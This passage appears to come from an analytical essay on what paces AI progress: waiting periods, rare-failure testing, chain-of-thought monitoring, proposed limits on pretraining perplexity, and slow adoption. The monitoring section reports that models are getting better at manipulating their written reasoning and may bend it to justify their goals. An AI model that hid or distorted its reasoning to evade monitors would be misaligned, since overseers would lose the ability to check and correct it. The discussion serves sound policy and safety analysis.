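As a remedy, Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If a developer produces a new frontier model every four months and each one depends on help from the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%.

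### Knowing what a trained model will do

A developer can build an excellent model while understanding very little about why training works. But to release it safely, the developer needs to know how that particular model will behave when millions of people use it. Similarly, doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, but no regulator today would approve a new one without trials.

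Tests provide some of this knowledge, but not enough about rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = 3. A developer who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a billion answers a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures. Most might be harmless, but even one would matter if it led to a successful attack on a power grid. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is doubtful for agents that meet situations nobody thought to test.

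A theory of generalization would help with this problem because it would predict how a model applies what it learned to new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this kind and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concluded that checking whether alignment methods worked was arguably even more important than the methods themselves. Without such a theory, the developer has to test and monitor a model to find out how it will behave in new situations, which takes time. Theory can therefore affect a release date even if nobody needed it to build the model.

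OpenAI's main tool is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. During training, OpenAI rewards the result and leaves the written reasoning alone, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise.
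- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

He expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", though he otherwise takes the economic view. In the same essay, he attributes progress in machine intelligence mainly to growing compute and describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. These positions are compatible because compute affects what developers can build, while confidence in monitoring affects what they can responsibly build or release.

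So far this bottleneck has only loosely limited deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only three days earlier. Pachocki considers that model significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

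### Proposals to limit perplexity

The limits on perplexity that Pachocki proposed in November would make that bottleneck binding. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached certain milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki chose perplexity because he regards better prediction as the main source of progress. Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that the milestones could include a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, and that developers would check one another's safety claims. The proposal includes no first limit or starting date, and no developer has adopted a limit yet.

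Developers can't get around a limit on perplexity just by using their chips more efficiently, as they could with a limit on training compute. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers it for this reason. Sam Altman hopes such a limit will give some substance to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies agreed to develop common safety standards.

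Kaplan replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, and it is easy to game. And if developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Pachocki's September essay suggests a reason to limit pretraining in particular. Better pretraining lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor can't see it, while the gains from reasoning training appear partly in text. But he also warns that enough training on very hard goals can teach a model that seems well aligned to bend its reasoning to justify whatever achieves those goals, which supports Kaplan. Nobody has shown which danger is greater, so limiting only pretraining means betting that unwritten reasoning is the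 greater one.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, analysed a simple version of the proposal to limit pretraining perplexity, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow AI. They start from four difficulties that Pachocki had acknowledged: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, does not correspond to specific dangers, ignores advances outside pretraining, and approaches an unknown minimum. They think a third party could fairly easily make perplexity comparable by building a shared test set. Advances outside pretraining worry them more, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce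 a superhuman AI researcher.

They add two problems of their own. One is gaming, which they illustrate with a model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, even though it could still do almost any job. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices, such as a new way to split text into tokens.

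The other problem is overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused and then takes effect all at once. Suppose a limit held for a year while methods improved threefold and developers' chips increased fivefold. When the limit ended, a developer could train with 15 times the effective compute the limit had allowed, and would soon return close to the old trend. Rivals could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues answer that the year gained may still justify the faster progress afterward, and that governments or companies might lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms as well.

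I think the milestone is the vaguest part of the proposal. Developers can measure loss to two or three decimal places, but they have no agreed measure of how well they understand a model, so a company that wants to continue can say it understands enough, and a cautious company can't easily prove it wrong. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that even a limit everyone obeyed would at most halve the pace of progress.

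### Whether organisations set the pace of use

After a developer releases a model, people still have to find uses for it. Many economists and some AI researchers think this step causes most of the delay. OpenAI describes a school of thought that regards AI as "normal technology", which will progress like earlier technologies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for a version of this view in 2025.

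Factory electrification is the standard example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not greatly raise the productivity of American factories until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Owners already had the motors and the theory of electromagnetism, but they still needed new buildings, new habits and managers who knew how to use the motors.

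In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani apply the same reasoning to much more capable AI. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If they are right, neither cheaper compute nor a better theory of learning would speed up those effects very much. They also see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

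The slow-adoption account fits individual use poorly. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. A programmer can start using a coding agent without waiting for a company to reorganise, and can quickly test whether the code works. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter of 2026, far faster than its customers could have redesigned their organisations. That spring it also had to limit customers' use because it was short of chips. In software, then, better models and the supply of compute strongly affected how fast use grew.

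Evidence from the wider economy is much more consistent with slow adoption. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Call centres should be among the easiest workplaces to automate, since their staff already work through text and speech. Yet the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October that worldwide call-centre employment had fallen only 5.3% from its peak in December 2023.

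These figures show that AI has been slow to affect work, but not that organisations are the cause. A company may also hold off because the model makes too many mistakes on work that nobody can check automatically. In that case better models would speed up adoption, and compute and methods would matter again. The chasm that Kapoor and his co-authors describe makes this more plausible, because it means models are weakest on much of the work that offices do. Aggregate statistics can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a more reliable model appears. If use jumped without any reorganisation, that would mean the model had been holding adoption back.

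Slow adoption could also limit training, because investors judge future demand partly from current sales. If most companies took decades to find profitable uses for AI, as factories did with electricity, developers would struggle to justify larger training runs. Rapid sales to programmers and other early users have prevented this so far, but those users are a small part of the workforce.
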